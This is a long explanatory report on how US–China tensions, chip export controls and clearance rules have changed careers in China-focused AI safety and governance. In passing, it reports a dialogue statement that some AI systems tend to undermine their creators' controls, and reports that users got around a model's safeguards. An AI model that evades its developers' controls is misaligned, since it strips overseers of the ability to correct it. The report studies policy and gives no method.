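# How US–China tensions changed careers in China-focused AI safety and governance

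## China-focused AI careers before and after 2022

China-focused AI safety and governance is a small field concerned with risks from advanced AI that involve China. AI safety means technical research on how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. AI governance covers the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that guide how people build and use AI. Some people in the field do safety research in Chinese laboratories. Others analyse Chinese AI policy for Western readers, translate documents, or arrange meetings between Chinese and Western experts. Much of the work aims at China–Western coordination, meaning shared understanding, standards or agreements on AI risk.

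The field took shape while relations between the United States and China were getting worse. In October 2022 the US government placed broad export controls on advanced AI chips for China. Export controls are rules that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may go to a foreign country or person. Several of the field's troubles began before these controls.

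### The jobs

The fullest description of the work is the 80,000 Hours career guide *China-related AI safety and governance*. 80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It helped start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways of helping others.

Technical researchers in China can work on subjects such as alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside it). They can do this at companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI, or in laboratories at Peking University, Tsinghua University and elsewhere. Governance researchers mostly work at think tanks and university departments with ties to the state. Those ties give them more direct access to policymakers than most Western think tanks have, and also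 make Chinese citizenship matter more than in the rest of the field.

Analysts at American and British think tanks write reports and brief officials. For example, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines the new China AI Safety and Development Association and the domestic and geopolitical obstacles it faces. Think tanks also lead or join track-two dialogues, which are policy meetings between people from two countries who do not hold government office. These talks can produce a shared statement. At an international dialogue in Shanghai in 2025, leading Chinese scientists and the other participants agreed that some current AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls.

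Translation is a harder way to make a living. Stanford's DigiChina project and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, both translate Chinese AI documents into English, but 80,000 Hours warns that full-time posts with this focus are scarce and suggests contract work. Translators also work from English into Chinese. According to *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, people who work on China and global priorities helped bring *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*, two English books on AI and existential risk, to Chinese readers.

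The last sizeable group is advisers inside companies. Tencent and Alibaba run policy research institutes, and DeepSeek has advertised a compliance job titled "AGI Legal Counsel". Western AI companies rarely advertise China-focused governance jobs, so someone with the right background may have to create one. Some of these companies may also avoid the subject for fear of bad press or a political reaction.

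### Where the path came from

Recommendations of this career path date back to *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, by Benjamin Todd and Brian Tse, which 80,000 Hours first published in February 2018 and updated in December 2023. Their main point, preserved in an early extract on Giving Compass, a website for donors, was that organisations in effective altruism wanted to understand China but struggled to find anyone who knew both the country and the movement's way of thinking.

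The current guide calls for at least 10 people with at least three years of relevant study or living in China, about four of them focused on AI. It suggests that 30 or more people try the path, in the hope of building a network of over 100 within two years. (These numbers may not all date from 2018.) Todd and Tse wanted a few strong connections with Chinese experts rather than a public campaign for effective altruism in China, because a bad first message is hard to take back and the Chinese government is often wary of outside groups that seek grassroots change.

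Jeffrey Ding's career illustrates the demand for Chinese-language skills. Ding was taking a master's degree at Oxford when the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started there and sought interns. Its list of qualifications included "Chinese language expertise preferred", as he recalled in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*. He got the internship and began a report on China's AI development. While working on it, he found a 500-page book on Chinese AI strategy by Tencent and a government-affiliated think tank, and he started emailing translated chapters to colleagues. Those emails grew into ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translations.

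By the time of Wiblin and Harris's interview *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (2020), Ding was GovAI's lead China researcher and had testified before a US congressional commission. Robert Wiblin, then research director at 80,000 Hours, said in the interview that some readers of the 2018 guide had struggled to work out what to do next, and called this a failing on 80,000 Hours' part. Ding advised people to study Mandarin if they already knew some or enjoyed languages. He thought machine translation had become good enough for others to read the best English analysis and order translations of the rest.

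### The case for the path, and its size

The 2018 guide covered pandemics, nuclear security and factory farming as well as AI. 80,000 Hours published a separate guide for AI, *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, on 9 February 2022, eight months before the chip controls.

Its central argument is economic. Reducing the risk from advanced AI benefits the whole world, but whoever does it bears the full burden, such as slower progress, so companies and countries will do too little of it if left alone. Competition makes this worse, because a developer who wants to be first has a reason to skimp on safety. China and the United States are also unlikely to start cooperating without deliberate effort, because they are close in power and have very different ideologies. 80,000 Hours adds that interest in AI safety is growing in China, that very few people work on the problem, and that knowledge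 of China stays useful if a career in AI doesn't work out.

80,000 Hours expects the median person on this path to have little impact. It recommends the path because the impact could be very large if several conditions hold: AI turns out to have very high stakes, coordination is a problem that people can solve but would not have solved anyway, and the person is in the right place when decisions must be made and judges them well. Someone on this path could also do harm, since one person who acts alone and misjudges a delicate contact can set back everyone else.

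The claim that very few people do this work rests on a rough calculation by 80,000 Hours. It guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance and that fewer than 10% of them worked on China–Western coordination, which gives fewer than 100 people. The only head count behind this estimate dates from October 2021 and covers two organisations, GovAI and the Partnership on AI, where 3 of 60 staff (including affiliates and research fellows) worked on China-related topics.

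Three in 60 is 5%, and 5% of 1,000 is 50 people, half the headline figure of "around 100". Both organisations are Western, so the count doesn't indicate how many people do such work at Chinese institutions. 80,000 Hours also changed "less than 100" people in governance to "around 100" in safety and governance together, without a separate count for the technical side. The number is a reasonable order of magnitude for 2021 but badly out of date for 2026, and the current guide still includes it with the 2021 date attached. The field has grown since 2018. 80,000 Hours has seen more people explore the area and more organisations do such work in and with China, and *Working on global priorities and outreach in China* describes a larger group of people on such paths, but neither gives a new head count.

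### What changed in the guide

80,000 Hours last updated the AI guide in February 2026. The oldest full text available for comparison is a version of 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths* that dates from July 2024 or later, because it links to an interview from that month with Sihao Huang, who works on US–China AI policy. Most of that version is probably much older than the link. It lists Chinese institutes "as of 2021", and its headings match the outline of a 48-minute audio reading, apparently the one released as 80k After Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths* (2023). The section on political risk was therefore in place by February 2023 at the latest. It may well have been in the original, since the latest political event it mentions is from March 2021.

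| Subject | Older text (July 2024 or later) | Text of February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizenship | Sorts jobs into three groups by how much citizenship matters | Describes hard citizenship requirements as rare outside jobs that need a security clearance |
| Foreigners who want to work in China | Need two years of relevant experience for a work visa, or one for some master's graduates | Can also look to the K visa, launched in October 2025 for foreign science and technology professionals |
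| Scrutiny of ties to China | Covers security clearances, some Western government jobs, and Chinese nationals who study or work on AI in the US | Adds some US settings where no clearance is involved |
| Chinese companies | Names four, with no warning about US trade restrictions | Names nine, and warns that Z.ai, Huawei and SenseTime face such restrictions |
| Size of the field | 3 of 60 staff; around 100 people | Same figures |
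| Strength of recommendation | "Sometimes recommended" | Same label |

The new warning about scrutiny goes beyond security clearances. 80,000 Hours now suggests that a Chinese citizen who hopes to become a China analyst at a US think tank should weigh the political situation first, even though few think-tank jobs need a clearance. Its evidence is thin. It cites one law firm, Nixon Peabody, which noticed a sharp rise in early 2025 in investigations of researchers with ties to China, and it concedes that the effect on job prospects is unclear. 80,000 Hours has also removed a statement that it knew of no restrictions on Chinese citizens at top AI laboratories in the US or UK, though it thought this could change.

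80,000 Hours' advice on employers lagged behind US trade rules. Its guide now warns that working at a trade-restricted company, or at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, could make it harder to get a US security clearance later or to join sensitive projects with American partners. The US Commerce Department put Huawei and SenseTime on its Entity List, the list of foreign organisations to which it restricts exports, in 2019. But the older version of the guide recommended Huawei as a place to do safety research and didn't mention the listing. The date a warning entered the guide is therefore weak evidence of when the pressure began.

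The earlier version already included other warnings. Helen Toner of CSET had suggested that long stays in China, or close contact with Chinese nationals, could make it harder to get a US security clearance. 80,000 Hours had also heard that a background in China, "possibly even just visiting", could rule people out of some Western government jobs. Both versions also include the counterexample of Matthew Pottinger, who reported from Beijing for years and later became US deputy national security adviser.

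80,000 Hours' rating of the China-focused AI path differs between sources. Both versions of the guide carry the label "Sometimes recommended", for careers that suit some people especially well. Yet in an undated 80,000 Hours thread, *Which career paths are highest-impact?*, the AI path joins the top ten while the broader "China specialist" path moves down. *Which of these career paths will 80,000 Hours list as the highest-impact*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, has the AI path among 11 priority paths in August 2024, and in 2025 80,000 Hours filed it under "Top-recommended careers". The broader 2018 guide is labelled "Recommended" on its own page but "Sometimes-recommended" in the 2025 archive. 80,000 Hours seems not to have kept its labels consistent, but they do not show a downgrade of the AI path as tension rose.

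### Tension before the chip controls

Governments on both sides had begun to make this kind of career riskier well before October 2022.

- November 2018: The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors also used it to charge academics with hiding Chinese posts or funding. The 2018 guide was nine months old.
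- September 2020: The UK began to require security vetting for students from certain countries, China among them, who wanted to do postgraduate work in AI and other subjects with possible military uses.
- March 2021: China imposed sanctions on European and British politicians, academics and institutions in response to Western sanctions on Chinese officials. The targets included the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), Europe's leading think tank on the country. The sanctions barred them from travel to China and from doing business there.
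- February 2022: The Justice Department ended the China Initiative, in the same month that 80,000 Hours published its AI guide.

The British vetting affected Chinese students who wanted to train in the West, while the MERICS sanctions affected European analysts who needed access to China and could now lose it because of what they published.

The pandemic also cut people off from China in these years, for reasons that had little to do with rivalry. Lo's *For America's next generation of China experts, the challenges go beyond language* profiled Patrick Beyrer, a 22-year-old American who had studied Mandarin since middle school and enrolled in a master's programme in Beijing. He could not enter the country because China had suspended standard visa processing for international students. Lo also found that political sensitivity was discouraging young people from researching China. For anyone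 who started out between 2020 and 2022, the effects of the pandemic are hard to separate from those of political sensitivity.

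## How the chip controls changed the work

According to the early career guides, the work mainly required knowledge of China. The export controls of October 2022 created a need for people who could read both a chip's specifications and the law that applies to it. The controls also closed part of the Chinese chip industry to Americans.

### The rule of October 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive technology, introduced the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wanted to keep advanced computing out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Its stated reasons did not include loss of control over AI, which is the main worry of many safety researchers.

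Companies now needed a licence to send China chips above a set level of performance, or computers containing them, and the bureau would review applications with a presumption of denial. The rule also covers foreign-made chips that depend on certain American technology or software.

The bureau placed similar limits on chipmaking equipment. It listed specific machines, including some that deposit very thin layers of cobalt or tungsten. It also required a licence for any item under its authority that the exporter knew would help make chips at an advanced Chinese plant. A plant counts as advanced if, for example, it makes processors at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or flash memory with 128 or more layers.

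The limits on "US persons" restricted careers directly. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone in the United States, and American companies. Since 12 October 2022 they have needed a licence to ship equipment to an advanced Chinese chip plant, arrange such a shipment or service the machines there, even if the equipment falls outside US export law. Earlier limits generally applied only to people who knew they were helping a weapons programme or a military intelligence service. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China mixes civilian and military industry too closely for anyone to be sure which one they are helping.

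Americans can still work for Chinese chipmakers, but they must stay away from the supply and repair of the companies' tools. This makes an engineer's job difficult, and perhaps a chief executive's even more so. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies that month. The bureau expected only five extra licence applications a year under the clause on shipments, which may be because few people would bother to apply when they would probably be refused.

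For most people in the field, the chip controls mattered because they changed what employers wanted to know. The controls did not target AI safety researchers. The US-persons clause concerns chip production, so it does not stop an American from doing alignment research at DeepSeek or Tsinghua. The bureau also left deemed exports (the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States) out of the new licence requirement for advanced chips, so a Chinese engineer at an American chip company didn't need a new licence under that requirement. The bureau did tighten the limits on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including SenseTime and two universities, the Beijing and Harbin institutes of technology.

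### A worked example: the A100 and the A800

Nvidia's A100 is a chip for training and running AI models. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it met two tests at once:

- **Processing performance:** trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to come to 4,800 or more.
- **Interconnect:** the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

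Nvidia lists the A100 at 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992, just over the threshold. The 16-bit figure gives the same score (312 × 16). Nvidia's data sheet also lists an 8-bit figure of 1,248 for "sparse" calculations, where the chip saves work by skipping zeros. The rule counts only dense calculations, so using the sparse figure would double the correct score. The A100's interconnect runs at exactly 600 GB/s, so the chip met both tests.

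Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800. Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that it could replace the A100, but that its interconnect ran at 400 GB/s. That was slow enough to escape the rule. Nvidia added that nobody could program the chip to go faster, which mattered because the rule also covered chips that users could program to reach 600 GB/s. Lee also noted that the government had restricted the A100 in late August 2022, so even the chip limits are slightly older than the October rule.

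An analyst told Lee that the slower interconnect was a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. But according to CSET, the Bureau of Industry and Security came to believe that such chips could train AI models nearly as well, and in October 2023 it removed the interconnect test. It kept the old performance threshold and added a limit on performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its size. This second limit can apply to chips with performance scores as low as 1,600, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

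| | A100 | A800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processing performance (threshold 4,800) | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Interconnect (threshold 600 GB/s) | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule | Yes | No |
| Licence needed for China after the 2023 revision | Yes | Yes |

People can analyse the chip controls without Mandarin, but they must be able to find the right number on a data sheet, guess how Nvidia will design around a threshold, and judge whether the redesigned chip can still train a large model. Few people had these skills. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) summarises one complaint that only a small group of experts in both semiconductors and export law could fully understand the 2022 rule. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation anyway.

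### The controls up to December 2026

Specialists then had to keep up with a policy that changed direction several times. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay within the US limits. The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Later that year the administration agreed to sales of the H200, a stronger chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation. H200 chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

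US approval was not enough to get Nvidia's H200 chips into China in large numbers. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress in July 2026 that very few had arrived. China began to admit some in August, case by case, for ByteDance and Tencent, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than depend on better ones from Nvidia. Analysts needed to understand Chinese industrial policy as well as American chip thresholds to foresee China's reluctance.

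Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The announcement came on 17 November, days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive under scrutiny over ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

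That same week the government moved to close a gap that had been open since 2022. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing, because the government sees a higher risk that chips sold there will reach unauthorised users.

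Some of the people who shape export controls do not work on them full time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the new rule. Someone who joined the Commerce Department to influence chip policy might have found that the decisive drafting was done elsewhere.

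### Why chips suit governance

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that people use to train and run AI models. Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting it. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and others gave an early full statement of the case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and rested it on four properties of AI chips:

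- They are detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity.
- They are excludable. A government can keep a chip from someone, whereas an algorithm is easy to copy once it is out.
- They are countable, so a rule can set a number.
- They come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them.

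The record since 2022 supports most of this, though less clearly on quantifying computing power and excluding people from it. Governments can count chips easily, but in 2022 the US government set a threshold that Nvidia could design around within weeks. Remote rental weakened exclusion because a company in Shenzhen can train a model on a chip in Malaysia without possessing it.

Knowledge of chips has two different uses in this field. The first is denial, which means keeping compute from a rival. Specialists in denial study smuggling routes, shell companies and loopholes, and can do so without China's consent. The second is verification, which means checking that both sides keep an agreement, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

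Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how verification could work. Chips in large data centres would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training. Inspectors would later check these snapshots against a record of the training run supplied by the developer. Governments would also track chip sales to prevent secret stockpiling. China would have to agree to this, and each side would want proof that inspectors could not steal its models. Specialists in verification therefore need Chinese counterparts, which people working to deny China chips mostly do not.

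Denying China chips can also make verification harder. If Chinese companies switch to Chinese chips, as Feldgoise thinks Beijing wants, outsiders will be less and less able to estimate how much compute China has from Nvidia's sales figures.

### How far the field has turned

Nobody appears to have counted job openings by subject, so the evidence that work shifted towards chips and competition comes from individual careers and publications, and is only suggestive.

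Heim worked on compute at GovAI, Ding's old employer, and then moved to RAND, a large American research organisation with long ties to the US military. RAND, which now has a China Research Center, published *Full Stack* in 2025, a study by Kyle Chan and others of how the Chinese state supports AI at every level from chips to applications. The study is useful to anyone who works on AI risk in China, but it mainly examines how much industrial policy will help Chinese AI, which could equally interest readers who don't care about safety. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that grew out of the effective altruism movement, published a report on the smuggling of AI chips into China in October 2023. GovAI has since published a paper on export promotion, or government help for companies that sell AI abroad. Market share is the natural measure of success in export promotion, which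 brings the subject close to competition framing, which treats AI policy chiefly as a contest that the United States must win against China.

The controls made chip expertise more valuable, but think tanks close to the field had started to build it years earlier, and some of the people who had it joined the government that wrote the rule. CSET published *AI Chips*, by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, in April 2020, and Khan later worked on technology at the White House National Security Council. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, also went to the White House, then took over at RAND in July 2022, three months before the rule.

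Work on engagement (talking and working with Chinese officials, companies and researchers on AI risk) also continued. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, first met in October 2023, a year after the controls, and have since met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Brian Tse, who co-wrote the 2018 guide, runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety with Chinese and foreign experts. 80,000 Hours still described track-two dialogues as part of the work in February 2026. The field seems to have kept engagement and added a new branch. The new branch probably has better access to the US government, while dialogue depends more on philanthropy and on Chinese hosts.

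### A hearing in Washington

Supporters of the shift to chip controls can argue that it gave safety researchers access to officials. Few officials in 2022 had time for arguments about misaligned AI, but many wanted to know how to slow China's military. A researcher who could explain why the A800 undercut the rule was useful to them, even if they had never thought about alignment. That researcher could then also argue for safety tests or better security at American AI companies.

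One objection is that the policymakers who listened to these analysts would accept only a narrow range of recommendations. Advice on how to close a loophole fits the framing of competition with China. Advice to share safety methods with Chinese laboratories, or to limit American training runs if China does the same, can sound like a concession to the rival, and an analyst whose access depends on being useful against China has a reason to leave it out. The bills that ABC News listed as before the US Senate in November 2026 fit this pattern. They would let Congress review chip licences, have the Commerce Department track AI chips, and make allies match American limits on Chinese chipmakers. The list is weak evidence that nothing else was being proposed, because a story about export controls will naturally list bills about export controls.

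Getting a hearing did not guarantee influence either. The administration approved H200 exports to China over the objections of China hawks, whose case against the exports was the one chip specialists were best able to support. In November 2026, President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to protect relations with Beijing.

The chip-tracking bill shows why some researchers may still think the bargain is worthwhile. Congress wants to know where chips are so that it can keep them from China. An inspector verifying an agreement with China would need the same information, but about American chips as well.

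## How ties to China affect access to jobs

Many jobs that directly influence chip policy are in the US government, and the more sensitive ones require a security clearance, a government decision that a person may access classified information. Ties to China can make a clearance hard to get. Most research at AI companies does not require one, but those companies have begun to vet their own staff.

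### How the US government decides on a clearance

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. They must be US citizens, and a government agency must sponsor them for a job that involves classified information, as Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *Personnel Vetting 101* (2026), a RAND guide for the US government. After a conditional job offer, the process has three main stages:

1. **Questionnaire.** The applicant reports foreign travel and any close or continuing contact with people who are not US citizens. Leaving something out can itself lead to refusal.
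2. **Investigation.** Investigators check the answers against records and interviews. They pass on what they find but do not make the decision.
3. **Judgement.** An official at the sponsoring agency, called an adjudicator, weighs the whole record.

This can take several months or longer. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test.

Adjudicators at every agency use SEAD 4, a directive in force since June 2017 and set out in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*. Agencies can add requirements of their own. Three of the 13 guidelines matter most for someone with ties to China:

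- **Allegiance** covers support for acts such as espionage or sabotage against the United States, and association with people who commit them. Ordinary study or work in China does not raise this concern by itself.
- **Foreign influence** covers relatives, friends, colleagues and financial interests abroad that someone could use to pressure or persuade the applicant.
- **Foreign preference** covers acts that put another country first, such as taking a post in its government. A second citizenship is not disqualifying in itself.

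Foreign influence is the usual obstacle to getting a security clearance. Adjudicators must consider which country an applicant's contact lives in, and whether its government tries to get secrets from Americans. The applicant can answer the concern by showing, for example, that they communicate with the contact only casually and rarely, or that their own ties to the United States are deep enough that they would put American interests first. If doubt remains, adjudicators must refuse the clearance.

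### Relatives in China

Walsh and colleagues tell security clearance applicants that there is "no country blacklist" and that adjudicators judge each case in context. In 2016, however, the lawyer Sheldon Cohen found that Americans with family in China almost always failed to get a clearance, as Aftergood reported that year in *Security Clearances and Presidential Authority*. "Winning the lottery has better odds," Cohen wrote, and he suggested that the government could save everyone the cost of a hearing by announcing a blanket refusal.

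Both accounts can be true, because adjudicators can judge each case separately and still refuse nearly everyone with a close relative in China, without using a blacklist. In each of these cases, the Chinese government seeks American secrets, and no one can prove that it will never put pressure on the relative, so the doubt counts against the applicant.

Cohen's odds may also be too pessimistic for applicants as a whole. He was writing about cases that went to a hearing, which happens only after the Defense Department sends the applicant a written statement of its objections. Applicants cleared without a dispute don't appear in these decisions.

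There appears to be no newer count. Individual rulings from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears disputes over clearances for contractors' employees, point in both directions:

- **2018:** A judge refused a clearance to a man who had lived in the United States for more than 30 years and had been a citizen for about 20. His father and two sisters lived in China, and he visited them almost every year, according to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 16-03625* (2018).
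- **2019:** An applicant's in-laws lived in China, but he was not close to them. The judge found that he had answered the concern about foreign influence, in the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 18-02408* (2019).
- **2022:** The same judge, Elizabeth Matchinski, refused an applicant over a spouse's family ties to China, in the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 20-01188* (2022).
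- **2025:** A judge ruled in favour of an applicant whose wife, the Defense Department alleged, was a Chinese citizen who worked for the Chinese government. The department appealed, according to a later document from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, so the ruling alone does not show that the applicant kept the clearance.

The four disputed cases show that there were exceptions to Cohen's "virtually always", but they can't be used to estimate a success rate. The 2019 ruling suggests that distance from the relatives helps.

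### Four invented applicants

An American who has spent a year at Tsinghua University can probably get a security clearance, but it is uncertain how long she would wait and how a particular agency would view her year in Beijing. No clearance guideline forbids study in China. She would report the trip and any friends or teachers she is still close to. Acquaintances she no longer speaks to should do little harm, but a Chinese partner or continued work with a Tsinghua laboratory would raise more serious concerns.

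**A naturalised citizen with parents in Guangzhou** meets the citizenship requirement, but he can hardly describe his contact with them as casual. The closest match is the man refused in 2018 despite three decades in the United States, so refusal is the likely outcome here too. Another agency might weigh the same facts differently. His position would improve if his parents emigrated and became US citizens, because they would no longer count as foreign contacts.

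Clearance decisions are hardest to predict for Americans who used to work for a company on the Entity List. The list does not ban a company's former staff from anything, and the SEAD 4 guidelines on foreign influence and foreign preference don't mention it. An adjudicator would probably ask about former colleagues, unsold shares and whether the work had helped the Chinese state or military. Someone who tested models for SenseTime and left five years ago should have a better case than someone who left last month and still owns stock. 80,000 Hours warns that such a job could make a clearance harder to get, which is a reasonable prediction from the rules.

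**A Chinese national** cannot get a US security clearance, however good her record. If she became a US citizen, she could apply, but she would face the same questions about her family as the man from Guangzhou. Most jobs at think tanks, universities and AI companies remain open to her in principle, subject to visas and export law.

### Americans who stay away from China

Some people rule themselves out before any official looks at their case. The main recent evidence is *America's China Talent Challenge* (March 2026), by a working group of the US-China Education Trust, a Washington nonprofit that promotes educational exchange. The group found a widespread belief among American students and scholars that time in China would keep them from getting a security clearance. Government agencies also reported that good candidates hesitated to apply because they feared refusal or a longer wait.

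The group consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals between September 2025 and January 2026, including universities, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Most of its members also travelled to Beijing. It did not run a survey, so it can't say how many students changed their plans. Many of the organisations consulted run exchange programmes and would benefit from more support for them. The group focused on the social sciences and humanities, so its findings are more useful for a future policy analyst than for a machine-learning researcher.

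The number of Americans studying in China fell steeply, mainly because China closed its borders to most students during the pandemic. The Institute of International Education, which counts Americans who study abroad for credit, recorded 11,639 in China in 2018–19 and 211 in 2021–22. This drop came before the chip controls of October 2022. USCET puts the current figure at fewer than 2,000 a year, most of them undergraduates on short programmes. Political tension may be one of several reasons so few have returned.

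The US government has also suspended funding for study in mainland China through Boren awards, Fulbright fellowships and the Critical Language Scholarship. Older career advice that Boren awards favour study in China is therefore out of date. Boren awards pay for language study and commit the recipient to a period of federal service, which made them a natural route into a China job in Washington. Students can still learn Mandarin in Taiwan, but they will learn less there about how Chinese institutions work.

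American universities have also made it harder to go to China. After the pandemic, many kept their programmes in China closed or moved them to Taiwan. Security rules written for science and engineering now slow down researchers in every subject. In some states, new laws have led public universities to cancel study trips and ban orders of books and datasets from China. These bans are a direct problem for anyone who analyses Chinese AI policy from documents.

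### Barriers on the Chinese side

Americans who have funding and a university willing to host them may still be unable to enter China, which has refused visas to some scholars because of the subject they study. Those who arrive find tighter censorship and less official data, and China's public warnings about foreign spies have made some institutions reluctant to host Americans. A few well-known exit bans, which stop a person from leaving the country, have frightened researchers and their families.

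USCET also found that incidents affecting American students and scholars remain extremely rare, and that many Chinese academics still want to work with them. Conditions vary widely by subject and institution. But Chinese intelligence agents have approached American students and, in a few documented cases, recruited them. Clearance investigators therefore have reason to ask about a year in Beijing, even if most students had nothing to report.

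Time in China has not kept everyone out of high office. Matthew Pottinger, the best-known example, was a reporter in Beijing before his White House job, though he served in between as an intelligence officer in the US Marines. Dennis Wilder, a member of the Education Trust's working group, studied Mandarin in Hong Kong and later held senior posts at the White House and the CIA. These examples don't show how often the government hires people with such backgrounds, because those it turned away rarely have a public biography that says so.

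### Foreign staff at AI companies

Export law can limit what foreign employees of American AI companies work on, even when the work is unclassified. The main restriction is the deemed export rule, under which a company may need a licence before showing a foreign employee controlled technology. This can include source code, chipmaking processes and certain AI training parameters, according to the law firm Buchalter (2026). Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so the rule mostly affects people on temporary visas.

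On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). The department was reacting to reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards and create cyber threats, and it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including its own foreign employees.

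A second letter on 26 June let those employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026). Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models. The original letter had applied to British engineers as well as Chinese ones, but it showed foreign staff that they could lose tools they needed for their jobs in an afternoon. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected, according to a report by The Information cited by Just Security.

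President Trump had taken a milder approach a week before the first letter. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, he told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies with security, including vetting staff. This could help companies avoid a California rule that employers who commission an outside investigation of a job candidate must disclose it and offer the candidate a copy. The government could keep sensitive findings to itself and send the company only a recommendation, so a researcher might never learn why they had lost access to a model.

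Ties to China could affect access to jobs for many AI researchers. Just Security cites a finding by MacroPolo, a research group, that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

### Why weapons evaluations are different

Some safety researchers ask a model for dangerous information to test whether it could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. If the model provides the information, its answer may be controlled technology, and letting a foreign tester read it may count as an export.

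Two sets of rules could apply. Commerce Department rules cover technology with both civilian and military uses. A company can apply for a licence for a Chinese employee, who must stay away from the controlled work until the licence is granted. State Department rules cover military technology, and the department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. The company can't always tell which rules apply until the model has answered, and by then the employee testing it has seen the information.

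Just Security concludes that companies may have to keep Chinese nationals out of some of these tests altogether. It favours excluding them only from work designed to draw out weapons information, and letting most foreign employees use the models after lighter checks. This is legal analysis and does not show what any particular company does. If companies follow this approach, Chinese researchers could still work on alignment or interpretability, but not on the weapons-related safety research that governments take especially seriously.

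### Company security since July 2026

The federal government appears to have issued no new rule on foreign staff at AI companies between July and early December 2026, but political pressure has grown. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept up with Chinese efforts to steal technology, as DiMolfetta reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). A bill introduced in the House on 13 August would keep certain foreign nationals out of the US national laboratories, according to AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would not apply to private AI companies.

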